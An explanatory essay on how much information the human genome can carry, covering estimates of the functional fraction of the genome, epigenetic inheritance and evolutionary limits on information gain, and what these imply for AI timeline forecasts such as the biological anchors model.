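# How much the human genome can specify about the mind, and what that implies for AI timelines

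## The question and the background it needs

The human genome is the full set of DNA that a person inherits. One copy has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the letters in which DNA stores information. The adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and 100 trillion or more synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A base pair can carry two bits at most, so the whole genome fits into less than a gigabyte, while a list of the brain's connections would take up many thousands of times that space. The inherited instructions for a newborn's brain must therefore be much shorter than a map of the adult brain. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long asked what this implies about which abilities could be innate and which a person has to learn. People who forecast the progress of AI also use these numbers, because a limit on how much the genome can specify might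 bear on how much engineers have to discover, or how much computation they have to buy.

The counts are less exact than they look. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk, Koren and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version without gaps, which has 3,054,815,472 base pairs. That version lacks the Y chromosome, which adds about 58 million. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies match at almost every position, so the second adds little information.

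The figure of 86 billion neurons, which Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* gives and thousands of scientific papers cite, is based on the brains of four men. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reanalysed those data together with a later set from five elderly women and concluded that the average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg et al., 2003) estimated that there are 150 trillion synapses in just the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. An error as large as the one in the neuron count makes no difference to a comparison in which one side is thousands of times larger than the other.

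### From DNA to a brain

DNA has two strands, each carrying a row of chemical bases of four kinds, abbreviated A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C always faces a G. Each base determines its partner, so the two together, called a base pair, count as one letter from a four-letter alphabet.

A gene, in the most common sense, is a stretch of DNA whose letters specify a protein. The cell copies the stretch into a related molecule, RNA, and then builds a chain of amino acids from the copy, using three letters for each amino acid. In June 2026, the gene catalogue GENCODE listed 19,442 human protein-coding genes and 35,885 human genes for long RNA molecules that do not code for proteins. Protein-coding letters make up about 1.5% of the human genome, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*.

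The remaining letters include regulatory sequences, which are stretches of DNA where particular proteins bind and raise or lower the rate at which the cell uses a gene. In a textbook example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a set of genes for digesting the sugar lactose. One protein must bind to the DNA beside these genes before the cell uses them heavily, and it does so only when glucose, a better food, is absent. A second protein blocks the genes until lactose arrives and makes it detach. The cell therefore makes the digestive enzymes when glucose is absent and lactose is present, and makes hardly any otherwise. Human genes follow the same principle, though each has many such sites and its activity usually varies by degrees. According to Mitchell and Cheney's *The Genomic Code* (2024), a DNA sequence directly encodes only which molecules will bind to which, and how strongly.

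DNA influences thoughts and habits indirectly, through the chemistry of cells, and mostly through the brain's development. A fertilised egg divides repeatedly, and its descendants carry essentially the same DNA. These cells become different because they contain different regulatory proteins, which turn on different genes. Some of those genes make more regulatory proteins, or signals that alter neighbouring cells. Some cells become neurons. A young neuron migrates to its place and grows branches called dendrites, which receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, which sends them. Marker molecules on the surfaces of other cells help the axon find its target, where it forms synapses. Experience then strengthens some synapses, weakens others and removes many.

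One gene can set off much of this. The psychologist Gary Marcus gives the example of pax-6 in his essay *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?* (2002). The protein that pax-6 makes turns on other genes, whose proteins turn on still others. This cascade of about 2,500 genes builds an eye, though pax-6 itself contains no picture of one. When the biologist Walter Gehring triggered the cascade on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there.

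This is why biologists now tend to compare the genome to a recipe rather than a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but Mitchell and Cheney point out that stretches of DNA don't correspond to parts of the body in this way. A recipe also leaves out the chemistry of baking, because the oven supplies it, and the genome likewise leaves out the physics by which proteins fold, membranes stretch and cells cling together. Mitchell and Cheney think even "recipe" is too vague for scientific use, but they agree that the genome needs to encode only what steers those processes.

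### Bits, bytes and description length

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a byte is eight bits. A base pair holds at most two bits, because two questions are enough to identify one of four letters (A, C, G or T). The first narrows the four letters to two, and the second picks between them. The genome's 3.1 billion base pairs therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a larger figure of three gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), probably because a plain text file uses a whole byte for each letter, four times as much as necessary.

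Storage space overstates the information in anything that follows a pattern. Take a string of a million digits, all of them 1. As plain text it occupies a million bytes. Yet this line in the programming language Python prints it:

`print("1"*1000000)`

The line has 18 characters, or 144 bits. The description length of a thing, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the digits of pi as a less obvious example. They look patternless, but a short program can print any number of them, so a million digits of pi also have a small description length.

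Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because each program produces at most one string and there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand bit strings of a given length have a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself.

The choice of programming language hardly affects these results. A program in one language can run in another if it includes a translator, so the two description lengths differ by no more than the translator's length, regardless of the string's length. A more serious limitation is that no general method can compute a description length. Finding a program that produces the string proves that the description length is at most that program's size, but a failed search for a shorter program doesn't prove that none exists.

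The genome and the machinery of a cell together produce the inherited part of a brain, so that part has a description no longer than the genome. This limit doesn't cover the whole adult brain, because experience and chance add information. Mitchell and Cheney note that development varies even between genetically identical animals in effectively identical surroundings. The limit also depends on the "language" of the genome, the chemistry of a living cell, which was already available to evolution but isn't available to a programmer. Something that takes few letters of DNA might therefore take much more computer code, or less.

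### Inherited information, brain share and subject matter

People arguing about the genome and the mind often confuse three quantities: how much information a person inherits, how much of it concerns the brain, and how much of that concerns particular topics.

The 775 million bytes are an upper limit on total inherited information. The actual amount is lower because only some of the genome's letters matter to the organism, and most estimates of this share, called the functional fraction, are well below half. Some biologists object that a child inherits more than DNA. The egg also contains proteins, and its chromosomes are packed so that some genes are accessible and others are not. Mitchell and Cheney accept this but add that the mother's own genome directed both the production of those proteins and the packing, which suggests that the egg adds less independent information than the objection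 implies.

The brain share is the part of the functional genome that concerns building and running the brain. Its size depends on what "concerns" means, so a figure for it means little without a definition. Neurons would die without the genes for burning sugar, but so would liver cells, so those genes are necessary for thought but not specific to it. Counting only the genes that no other organ uses would exclude too much, because the same regulatory proteins do different jobs in different parts of the embryo. Mitchell and Cheney regard this reuse as so extensive that nobody can tie a protein, considered in isolation, to a particular tissue.

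The innate prior is everything about how a brain learns and behaves that inheritance, rather than experience, determines. Some of it may serve learning in general, such as a rule for when a synapse should grow stronger. The rest is domain-specific content, meaning innate structure that serves one subject, such as faces, snakes or grammar.

The indigo bunting, a North American songbird, steers by the night sky when it migrates. In an experiment that Marcus describes, the ecologist Stephen Emlen raised three groups of buntings in a planetarium. Birds that never saw stars headed off in random directions, while birds that saw a normal sky oriented themselves normally. The third group grew up under a false sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse instead of Polaris, and these birds behaved as though Betelgeuse marked north. The buntings had inherited a way of making a star map, by finding the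 point around which the sky turns, rather than the map itself. Marcus takes this as a case of genes building a computing device and leaving the facts to experience. That is right, but the device works on stars and serves navigation, so it is also domain-specific. It may also take very few bits to specify, so a count of bits may be a poor guide to importance.

An upper limit on the total information we inherit also limits how much of it can specify the brain and how much can encode domain-specific content. Concluding from the genome's size that the mind has little built into it requires separate evidence about both amounts.

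### AI timelines and the uses of the genome

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, usually given as a spread of probabilities over future years. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contains an influential one. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then asked when somebody could afford it.

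Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, connected to 800 artificial neurons. The strength of each connection is a parameter, and there were about 600,000 in all. With the strengths set at random, the network named the right digit one time in ten, no better than guessing. They trained it by showing it examples and slightly adjusting the parameters after its errors, so that what it learned was stored in the parameters. After about 20 passes through the examples, it was right 98% of the time.

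The examples are the training data, which for a language model are mostly text. Engineers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood. The comparison is about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

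Training compute is the total arithmetic needed to train a model. Forecasters count it in FLOP, which are single operations on decimal numbers. In a simple network, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input, so doubling the parameters doubles the arithmetic, and doubling the data doubles it again. Cotra also assumes that a model with more parameters needs more data, so a higher guess about the number of parameters raises her compute estimate by increasing both the arithmetic per input and the amount of data.

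The compute requirement and the growth rate of the effective compute supply together give a date. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives about 10^23 FLOP for training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. To use invented round numbers, if transformative AI needs 10^30 FLOP and the effective supply grows tenfold a year, the supply must grow by a factor of ten million, which takes seven years. A requirement a thousand times greater would take ten years. Cotra's own inputs led to a date in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers implausibly late. He puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

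People have used the genome in forecasting AI timelines in three ways. The first is to argue that the genome is so small, and the part that specifies the brain smaller still, that it can specify only a fairly simple learning algorithm, which researchers might find sooner than the brain's complexity would suggest. The second is Cotra's genome anchor, one of six hypotheses she weighed. In it she supposes that a transformative model needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and calculates the training compute from that number. The third is in a dispute over whether evolution was the brain's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. Those who think it was say that comparing a person's 200 million tokens with a model's trillions is unfair. Patel replies that the genome has no room for the parameters that such pretraining would have had to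 store.

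## How much information the genome holds, and how much of it matters

### The raw count and how far it shrinks

The ceiling of 775 megabytes is for one copy of the genome, though most cells carry two. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) uses a figure of 6.4 billion letters for the pair, which would make 1.6 gigabytes at two bits each. But given one copy, we can record the other as a list of differences. The copies from mother and father differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, or about three million places. Recording the distance to the next difference takes about 11 bits, and recording which of the three other letters is there takes up to 1.6 more, so the whole list needs about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, less than 1% of the first copy. Longer insertions and deletions add too little to matter here.

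The first copy also contains a lot of repetition. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) lists a sequence called Alu, about 300 letters long, that occurs more than a million times and makes up about 11% of human DNA. If the copies were all identical, one copy and a list of addresses could replace them, and would take up about 4 megabytes instead of 75 or more. But each copy has picked up its own random changes since it arrived, and a program that reproduces the DNA exactly has to store every change. Compression programs designed for DNA shrink the human sequence by only about a fifth, to a little over 600 megabytes.

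Because of those random changes, compression can't separate useful DNA from useless DNA. A random change in a stretch that does nothing takes as many bits to store as one in a vital gene. To find out how much of the 775 megabytes affects the organism, biologists have to work out which letters matter, and they have disagreed for years about what "matter" should mean.

### Two meanings of "functional"

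Biologists who study the genome disagree about what makes a stretch of DNA functional. On the causal-role definition, it is functional if it does something in the cell, for example if proteins bind to it. On the selected-effect definition, it is functional only if natural selection maintains it, so that at least some changes to it would leave their carriers with fewer descendants. Similarly, a heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping counts as its function under the selected-effect definition, because it explains why animals have hearts.

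The best-known high estimate comes from *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012), which uses a version of the causal-role definition. ENCODE is an international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA. The consortium produced 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types. In some experiments, it sequenced the RNA in cells to see which DNA they had copied. In others, it used antibodies to pull out particular proteins along with the DNA attached to them, or applied an enzyme that cuts DNA where the packaging leaves it exposed. It counted a segment as functional if the segment encoded a defined product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature in at least one cell type. 80.4% of the genome met this test.

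The broadest categories account for most of that figure. RNA copying covered 62% of the genome, and chemical marks on histones, the proteins DNA winds around, covered 56%. Sites where regulatory proteins bind covered only 8.1%. Much of the RNA comes from introns, stretches inside genes that a cell copies and then cuts out before it builds the protein. Protein-coding genes span at least a third of the genome from end to end, although their coding letters make up little more than 1%. The consortium therefore counted a large amount of DNA as functional merely because it lies between the useful parts of a gene.

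Some of ENCODE's own scientists later conceded that biochemical signatures can arise by chance and cannot prove function on their own (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, 2014). Their example was GATA1, a protein that has to bind at certain regulatory sites in developing red blood cells but also binds at many other sites, where nobody has detected any effect. ENCODE has since narrowed its definition to biochemical activities that have a role in regulating genes or the genome (*Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, 2020).

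Much of the remaining DNA also has a good explanation that doesn't involve any benefit to people. About half the genome consists of transposable elements and their remains, sequences that can, or once could, insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the DNA. *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) argues that these became common simply because they were good at multiplying. In Smith's table, the pufferfish also has about as many genes as a human being but only an eighth as much DNA, so a vertebrate can evidently have a working brain without most of the DNA in the human genome.

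The dispute has continued into 2026. Cells copy about three quarters of the genome into RNA, and sceptics have attributed most of this to imprecise machinery that starts copying in random places. *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (2026) tested that explanation by comparing the real genome with random DNA. According to Cai (2026), in *“Dark” or “Junk”?*, the study used a neural network to predict where copying would start in reversed and shuffled versions of the human sequence. The real genome produced more RNA than the random versions would, which is evidence against pure noise but doesn't show that people need the extra RNA. Transposable elements carry their own signals for getting copied, which evolved because they helped the elements spread. The remains of these elements make up half the genome, and that alone could well raise the amount of RNA above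 the random level.

### Estimates from natural selection

The selected-effect definition is the relevant one for bounding inherited information. If no change to a stretch of DNA would affect the organism, its sequence can't specify anything about the organism. Biologists measure this kind of function by looking for purifying selection, which removes harmful changes and so leaves important stretches less altered than the rest.

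In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals and located every place where one had gained or lost letters relative to the other. In DNA without a function, these insertions and deletions fall at random, so the distances between them follow a predictable curve on which long distances are rare. The genomes contained many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than the curve predicts. The excess gives an estimate of how much DNA has been protected by selection in both species.

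Comparing human and mouse gave only about 69 million letters, or 2.2% of the human genome. Comparing human and horse, whose DNA has diverged less, gave about 111 million. Simulations in which functional DNA stayed in place didn't reproduce this trend, so Rands and colleagues concluded that stretches of DNA gain and lose functions over time. They estimated that half of the functional DNA outside protein-coding sequence turns over in about 130 million years, compared with more than a billion years for protein-coding sequence. To estimate how much DNA is functional in humans now, they extrapolated the trend to zero divergence and got 253 million letters, or 8.2% of the genome. Their 95% range of 7.1% to 9.2% excludes any error from the extrapolation, which assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant.

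A much larger comparison gave a somewhat higher figure. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) used genomes from 240 species, aligned by the Zoonomia project, to score each human letter by how little it varied across the species. Their baseline was ancestral repeats, which are remains of transposable elements old enough that many of the species share them. They assumed these repeats had changed freely. The excess of high scores over this baseline implied that at least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the genome, are under purifying selection. They could identify only 101 million of these individually with confidence, and 80% of those lay outside protein-coding sequence. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the share as 11.6% because he divides the same 332 million by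 the 2.85 billion letters analysed.

Mattick and Dinger defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* (2013), arguing that the conservation measures are circular because researchers assume that transposon remains have no function and then use them to show how little of the genome has one. Rands and colleagues checked that assumption. They found that insertions and deletions in nearly all the ancestral repeats fit the pattern for DNA that changes freely. A second baseline, changes within genes that leave the protein the same, gave similar measurements of how far species had diverged.

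Comparisons between species also can hardly detect DNA that became functional only in the human line. Variation among living people can reveal such DNA, because harmful variants tend to stay rare. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) uses this variation to estimate that mutations are harmful at 9.0% to 9.2% of the letters outside protein-coding sequence. Adding the coding letters brings the total to about 10% of the genome. The three methods have different faults, but their estimates all fall between 8% and 12%, so 10% is a reasonable working figure.

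### The limit from harmful mutations

Another argument, set out in *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014), uses mutation rates rather than sequence comparisons to estimate an upper limit on the functional fraction. Each child is born with 70 to 150 new mutations. If most of the genome mattered, many of them would be harmful, and the damage would accumulate faster than selection could remove it. Statistical estimates suggest that people can sustain 2 to 10 harmful new mutations per generation, and on that basis at most about 10% of the genome could be functional.

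Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, worked out the cost in children. Let *u* be the chance that a functional letter suffers a harmful mutation in one generation, and *n* the number of functional letters in both copies of the genome together. Relative to a person with no harmful mutations, average fitness is

(1 − 2*u*)^*n*

and the average number of children per person that keeps the population steady is one divided by this. Graur took the lowest value of *u* that he considered possible, 4 in 10 billion. If 80% of the genome were functional, average fitness would then be about 0.02, and every couple would need about 102 children, of whom 100 would die or fail to reproduce. At 15% the requirement falls to about four children per couple, roughly the most he thought a human population could sustain, so he set the ceiling there. The abstract on PubMed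 gives 25% instead. So does the University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, which puts the likely share at 10% to 15%.

But the formula gives absurd answers with more realistic inputs. Graur estimates from laboratory data that about 40% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, which makes *u* at least ten times the value he used to calculate his ceiling. At that rate, each couple would need 24 children even if only 5% of the genome were functional. Graur acknowledges that the ceiling would fall below 2%, which he calls "clearly false". He infers that the harmful share must be much smaller, but one could equally infer that something is wrong with the formula.

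Galeota-Sprung and colleagues identify what that might be. Graur measures everyone against a person who carries no harmful mutations, and with 5% of the genome functional the chance of such a person is about *e*^−320. Nobody like that has ever lived, so the rest of the population doesn't have to make up for falling short of them. A more realistic comparison is between the average person and the fittest of a billion, whose advantage comes to about

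*e*^(5√(*nus*))

where *s* is the fitness a person loses by carrying a typical harmful mutation on both copies, and *n* now counts each position once instead of twice. With 5% of the genome functional and *s* at 1%, the fittest person is 1.56 times as fit as the average. With the entire genome functional the ratio is 7.4, or 1.9 if *s* is 0.1%. Those ratios are hardly impossible, and Galeota-Sprung and colleagues conclude that the burden of mutations sets no low ceiling. They still regard many of the criticisms of ENCODE's 80% as sound. The case for a figure near 10% therefore has to rest on the sequence comparisons, which don't depend on this argument.

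### Why a functional letter carries less than two bits

Ten per cent of the genome is 310 million letters. At two bits each, they would hold 620 million bits, or 78 megabytes. This assumes that only one of the four letters works at each site, but often several do. If *k* of the four letters work equally well, the site carries 2 − log₂ *k* bits. That is two bits when one letter works, one bit when two do, 0.4 bits when three do, and none when all four do.

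Protein-coding DNA has many sites of this kind. There are 64 possible groups of three letters and only 20 amino acids, so more than one group specifies most amino acids. For example, GCA, GCC, GCG and GCT all specify alanine, so their third letter doesn't affect which amino acid is used. As expected, Christmas and colleagues found significant constraint at 74.1% of sites where any change alters the amino acid, compared with 18.5% of sites where no change does. Proteins also keep working after many substitutions of one amino acid for another.

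Graur's 40% allows a rough estimate of the average number of bits per site. Every letter has three possible replacements, so if 40% of replacements do harm, the average site has 1.2 harmful ones. If the harm is concentrated in as few sites as possible, 40% of the sites permit no change and the rest permit any, and the average is 0.8 bits. If it is spread as evenly as possible, most sites have one harmful replacement and the others have two, and the average is about 0.5 bits. The 310 million letters would then hold between 21 and 31 megabytes.

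| Estimate | Functional letters | At two bits each | At 0.5 to 0.8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues (8.2%) | 253 million | 63 MB | 17–25 MB |
| Working figure (10%) | 310 million | 78 MB | 21–31 MB |
| Christmas and colleagues (10.7%) | 332 million | 83 MB | 22–33 MB |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the 40% comes from protein-coding DNA and most functional DNA is regulatory. The 40% best fits the estimate by Rands and colleagues, because they counted whole protected stretches, including letters within them that can change freely. Christmas and colleagues counted letters that themselves vary little, and those probably carry more information each. These uncertainties don't change the comparison with the brain much. Even ENCODE's 80%, at a full two bits per letter, comes to about 620 megabytes, which is still thousands of times too small for a list of the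 brain's connections.

Regulatory DNA probably carries fewer bits per letter than protein-coding DNA, because the sequences that regulatory proteins bind are mostly short and many variants of each will work. Mattick and Dinger were right that such DNA can change a good deal and still function. Rands and colleagues cite studies of enhancers, regulatory sequences that raise a gene's activity, from the human embryonic heart. Evolution has conserved these enhancers only weakly, yet most of the human versions were still active in the hearts of mouse embryos. Mattick and Dinger argued from this flexibility that more of the genome is functional than conservation suggests. That may be true, but DNA that can work with many different sequences holds correspondingly less information. *Long-term evolution of regulatory DNA sequences. Part 2* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that regulatory DNA will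 tend to evolve so that as many sequences as possible work and selection has to accumulate as little information as possible.

Some DNA may matter only for its length. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* (2026) reports that in wild populations of the roundworm *C. elegans*, selection removes most structural mutations, such as large insertions and deletions, whether they fall inside genes or between them. One possible reason is that some stretches act as spacers, keeping an enhancer at the right distance from the place where copying of its gene begins. If any letter in a 1,000-letter spacer could change harmlessly, the spacer would carry about ten bits, enough to specify its length, rather than the 2,000 bits given by counting two bits per letter. If the human genome has many spacers, the functional fraction could be well above 10%, but the spacers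 would add very little information.

### Inheritance outside the DNA sequence

All these figures cover only the DNA sequence, but a child starts life as a complete cell inside a mother. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes other things that affect how genes are used, including the folding of the chromosomes and epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags on the DNA or its histones. It quotes the biologist Adrian Woolfson, who considers the layers of information outside the genome "equally important". The article also lists diet, microbes and culture as outside influences. These shape a person, but they mostly count as experience, which a limit on inheritance excludes by definition. Some of what happens in the womb also counts as experience. For example, a newborn who prefers its mother's voice has already been hearing it for weeks.

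Epigenetic marks are a better candidate for extra inheritance, because cells copy them when they divide. The most common mark on DNA itself is a methyl group, usually attached where a C is followed by a G. ENCODE's figures imply about 14 million such places outside repetitive DNA. If each holds one bit, marked or unmarked, one copy of the genome could carry less than 2 megabytes this way. Most of that doesn't reach the next generation, because mammals erase most of these marks early in the embryo and again in the cells that will become eggs and sperm. The embryo then lays down new patterns as its cells specialise. ENCODE found that 96% of the sites it examined differed between cell types, which is what we'd expect if the marks are mainly a product of development. Marks on histones are harder to count, but sperm discard most of their histones.

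The egg raises a deeper difficulty, because DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. Smith's survey of genomes includes a virus, ΦX174, with only 10,772 bits of DNA. It reproduces by infecting the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome runs to 9.4 million bits, and using its machinery. Judging the complexity of the whole process by the virus's DNA would underestimate it by a factor of nearly a thousand. A human embryo also depends on machinery it didn't make, but the instructions for the egg and the womb are in the human genome rather than another species', so the 775 megabytes already include them. This is the reasoning behind Mitchell and Cheney's reply, and the Quanta article supports its premise by reporting that the proteins and RNA molecules that regulate the genome are themselves products of the genome.

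The reply doesn't fully answer the point about the egg, because no cell has ever assembled itself from DNA alone. Each egg grew out of an earlier cell that already had membranes and proteins. Smith therefore says that predicting a person's development would require both the rules by which the molecules interact and the starting state of the fertilised egg. We can crudely estimate how much data it would take to describe that state. If the egg contains 20,000 kinds of protein, and ten bits are enough to record the amount of each, the list takes 25 kilobytes. Recording the amounts separately for a hundred regions of the egg would take 2.5 megabytes, though much of that would be predictable from the mother's genes. So the egg might add a few megabytes to the tens of megabytes in the functional DNA.

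## How much information natural selection can write and keep

The tens of megabytes of information in the functional genome accumulated through natural selection, which works through deaths and missed births. A population can survive only a limited number of these in each generation, and copying errors keep erasing some of the information gained. Several researchers have therefore estimated how fast a genome can gain information and how much it can keep. Their estimates differ by a factor of thousands, largely because the researchers treat sexual reproduction differently.

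### What a bit costs

Suppose one animal in eight carries a gene variant that protects it from a disease, and the disease kills all the others. Selection has narrowed eight possibilities to one, which takes three yes-or-no questions, so the population has gained three bits. In general, when selection spreads a variant from frequency *p* to the whole population, the population gains log₂(1/*p*) bits. That is one bit if half the population already had the variant, and about 14 bits if it began as a new mutation in one of 20,000 individuals.

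Selection is usually more gradual. Suppose each individual has one copy of the gene, and those without the variant have a slightly lower chance, by an amount *s*, of living to breed. When a share *x* of the population carries the variant, a share *s*(1 − *x*) dies in that generation for lack of it, and *x* rises by about *sx*(1 − *x*). Each small rise d*x* therefore costs d*x*/*x* deaths, as a share of the population. Adding these up from *p* to 1 gives a total of

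ln(1/*p*)

times the population size. The advantage *s* has dropped out, because a weak advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations to spread. For the new mutation among 20,000 individuals, the bill comes to about 198,000 deaths or missed births, ten times the population.

### How fast a genome can gain information

In 1961, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used the deaths that selection requires to calculate a limit on how fast it can add information to the genome. Each bit requires deaths equal to ln 2, or about 0.7, times the population size, so a population that can survive losing a share *L* of its members per generation gains at most *L*/ln 2 bits in that time. Kimura took *L* to be about 0.2, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that our ancestors had gained on the order of 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period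 some 500 million years ago.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar limit that he first derived in 1995. If couples have *c* children on average, a species gains at most about log₂(*c*/2) bits per generation. That is one bit if couples have four children, two of whom survive to replace their parents, and three bits if they have sixteen. The limit covers all of a species' genes together, because selection acts on them through the same deaths. Worden thinks it holds for sexual species too, though he concedes that his proof isn't rigorous.

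The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of *G* bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. If the bits start out random, individuals have *G*/2 good ones on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Losing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. For a genome of 100 million bits, the average gain is about 4,000 good bits in one generation.

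MacKay found that this pace depends on sex. Without it, an individual's descendants are copies except for new mutations. Most mutations are harmful, so selection soon runs out of useful differences and the rate falls to about one bit per generation. Recombination, which shuffles the parents' DNA in their children, keeps producing some individuals with more good bits than either parent and others with fewer. The death of an individual with fewer good bits can then remove many bad bits at once.

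The two sides also measure different things. MacKay counts good letters in the genome, while Worden measures how narrowly selection has concentrated a species' observable traits, so that a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half do. A puzzle from a reader's comment on a 2007 blog post about speed limits shows how far such measures can diverge. Alice has to guess the answers to a true-or-false test, and Bob, who has stolen the answers, can send her a single bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score on 100 questions rises from 50 to 50.5. If he instead tells her whether most of the answers are "true", she can give the more common answer to every question and expect to score about 54.

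Worden mainly objects to MacKay's assumption that good bits add up. He argues that fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if any of its enzymes fails. That alone doesn't justify his limit, because MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and ranking by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking by the sum of their logarithms. Worden's objection is stronger where a variant is useless unless several others accompany it, as may happen when a new organ evolves.

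In his own example, a fish evolves an electric sense that requires 40 bits, in ten steps of four bits, each worth 2% in fitness. Each step begins with one fish in sixteen carrying the change and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten steps, one after another, take 1,300 generations, so the fish gains only 0.03 bits per generation. But if the steps don't depend on each other, a sexual population can spread all ten at once, in about 130 generations.

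Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They imagine evolution running many times from the same start, with and without selection, and measure in bits how far selection shifts the probabilities of the outcomes. If selection always fixes the same *n* letters and leaves the rest to chance, the genome contains 2*n* bits. In each generation, they proved, the gain is at most

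*kNC*

where *N* is the population size and *k* is 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal the individuals are in fitness. To calculate it, divide each individual's fitness by the average to get *w*, and take the average of *w* log₂ *w*. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, *C* is one bit.

Kimura and Worden derived limits of roughly *C*, so this limit is higher by a factor of the population size. The earlier calculations gave lower limits because they left out chance. In a finite population, chance eventually makes some variants universal and eliminates others, and weak selection can change the odds with very few deaths. Under strong selection, most of the deaths only make a variant spread sooner. In the extreme case where only carriers of a new mutation can breed, the population gains just one bit for each unit of *C*,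 as in the older limits.

With a population of 10,000 and *C* at a modest 0.03, the formula permits 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could gain 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's raw capacity, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. Their result removes the proof that evolution must be slow, without showing that it has been fast. It also fits the finding that many traits in living populations depend on large numbers of variants with small effects.

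### How much a genome can keep

A species needs selection to remove copying errors even when it gains no new genetic information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, tries to estimate the largest genome that selection could maintain this way. It starts from the claim that each harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 people before it kills somebody, while a lethal one kills its first carrier. Every letter that matters therefore takes the same amount of selection to protect, however much it matters. Mammals miscopy about one letter in 100 million per generation, and Yudkowsky estimated that selection gives them about one bit per generation. He concluded that they could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, which at two bits each is 25 megabytes.

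The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that a genome could in principle protect far more information by using an error-correcting code, in which some genes compensate for copying errors in others. He doubted that real organisms do so on the necessary scale. Simulations provided stronger evidence against the argument. Yudkowsky wrote a program in which couples had four children and the fitter half survived, and it preserved more information than his argument allowed. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote it to run faster. With 1,000 individuals, 1,000-letter genomes and an error rate of one in 200, about 200 letters should survive intact by Yudkowsky's argument, but about 947 did.

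Sexual reproduction again preserved more information. When another reader switched the program to asexual reproduction with an error rate of one in ten, it preserved 6 letters, compared with 20 under random mating. Halving the error rate in the asexual version roughly doubled the number of letters preserved, as Yudkowsky had expected.

A summary of the discussion on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's early blog posts, locates the mistake. Even if each mutation causes one death, each death can remove more than one mutation. Suppose individuals carry *m* harmful mutations on average. With random mating, the number varies from one individual to the next by about √*m*, so eliminating the worse half lowers the average by about that much. A genome of *G* letters with an error rate of *μ* acquires *Gμ* new mutations per generation. The two balance when

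√*m* = *Gμ*, or *m* = (*Gμ*)²

and most of the genome stays intact as long as *m* is much smaller than *G*, which means that *G* must be much smaller than 1/*μ*². For human beings, 1/*μ*² is about 10^16 letters, millions of times the size of the genome. If all 3.1 billion letters mattered, each copy would carry only about a thousand harmful mutations.

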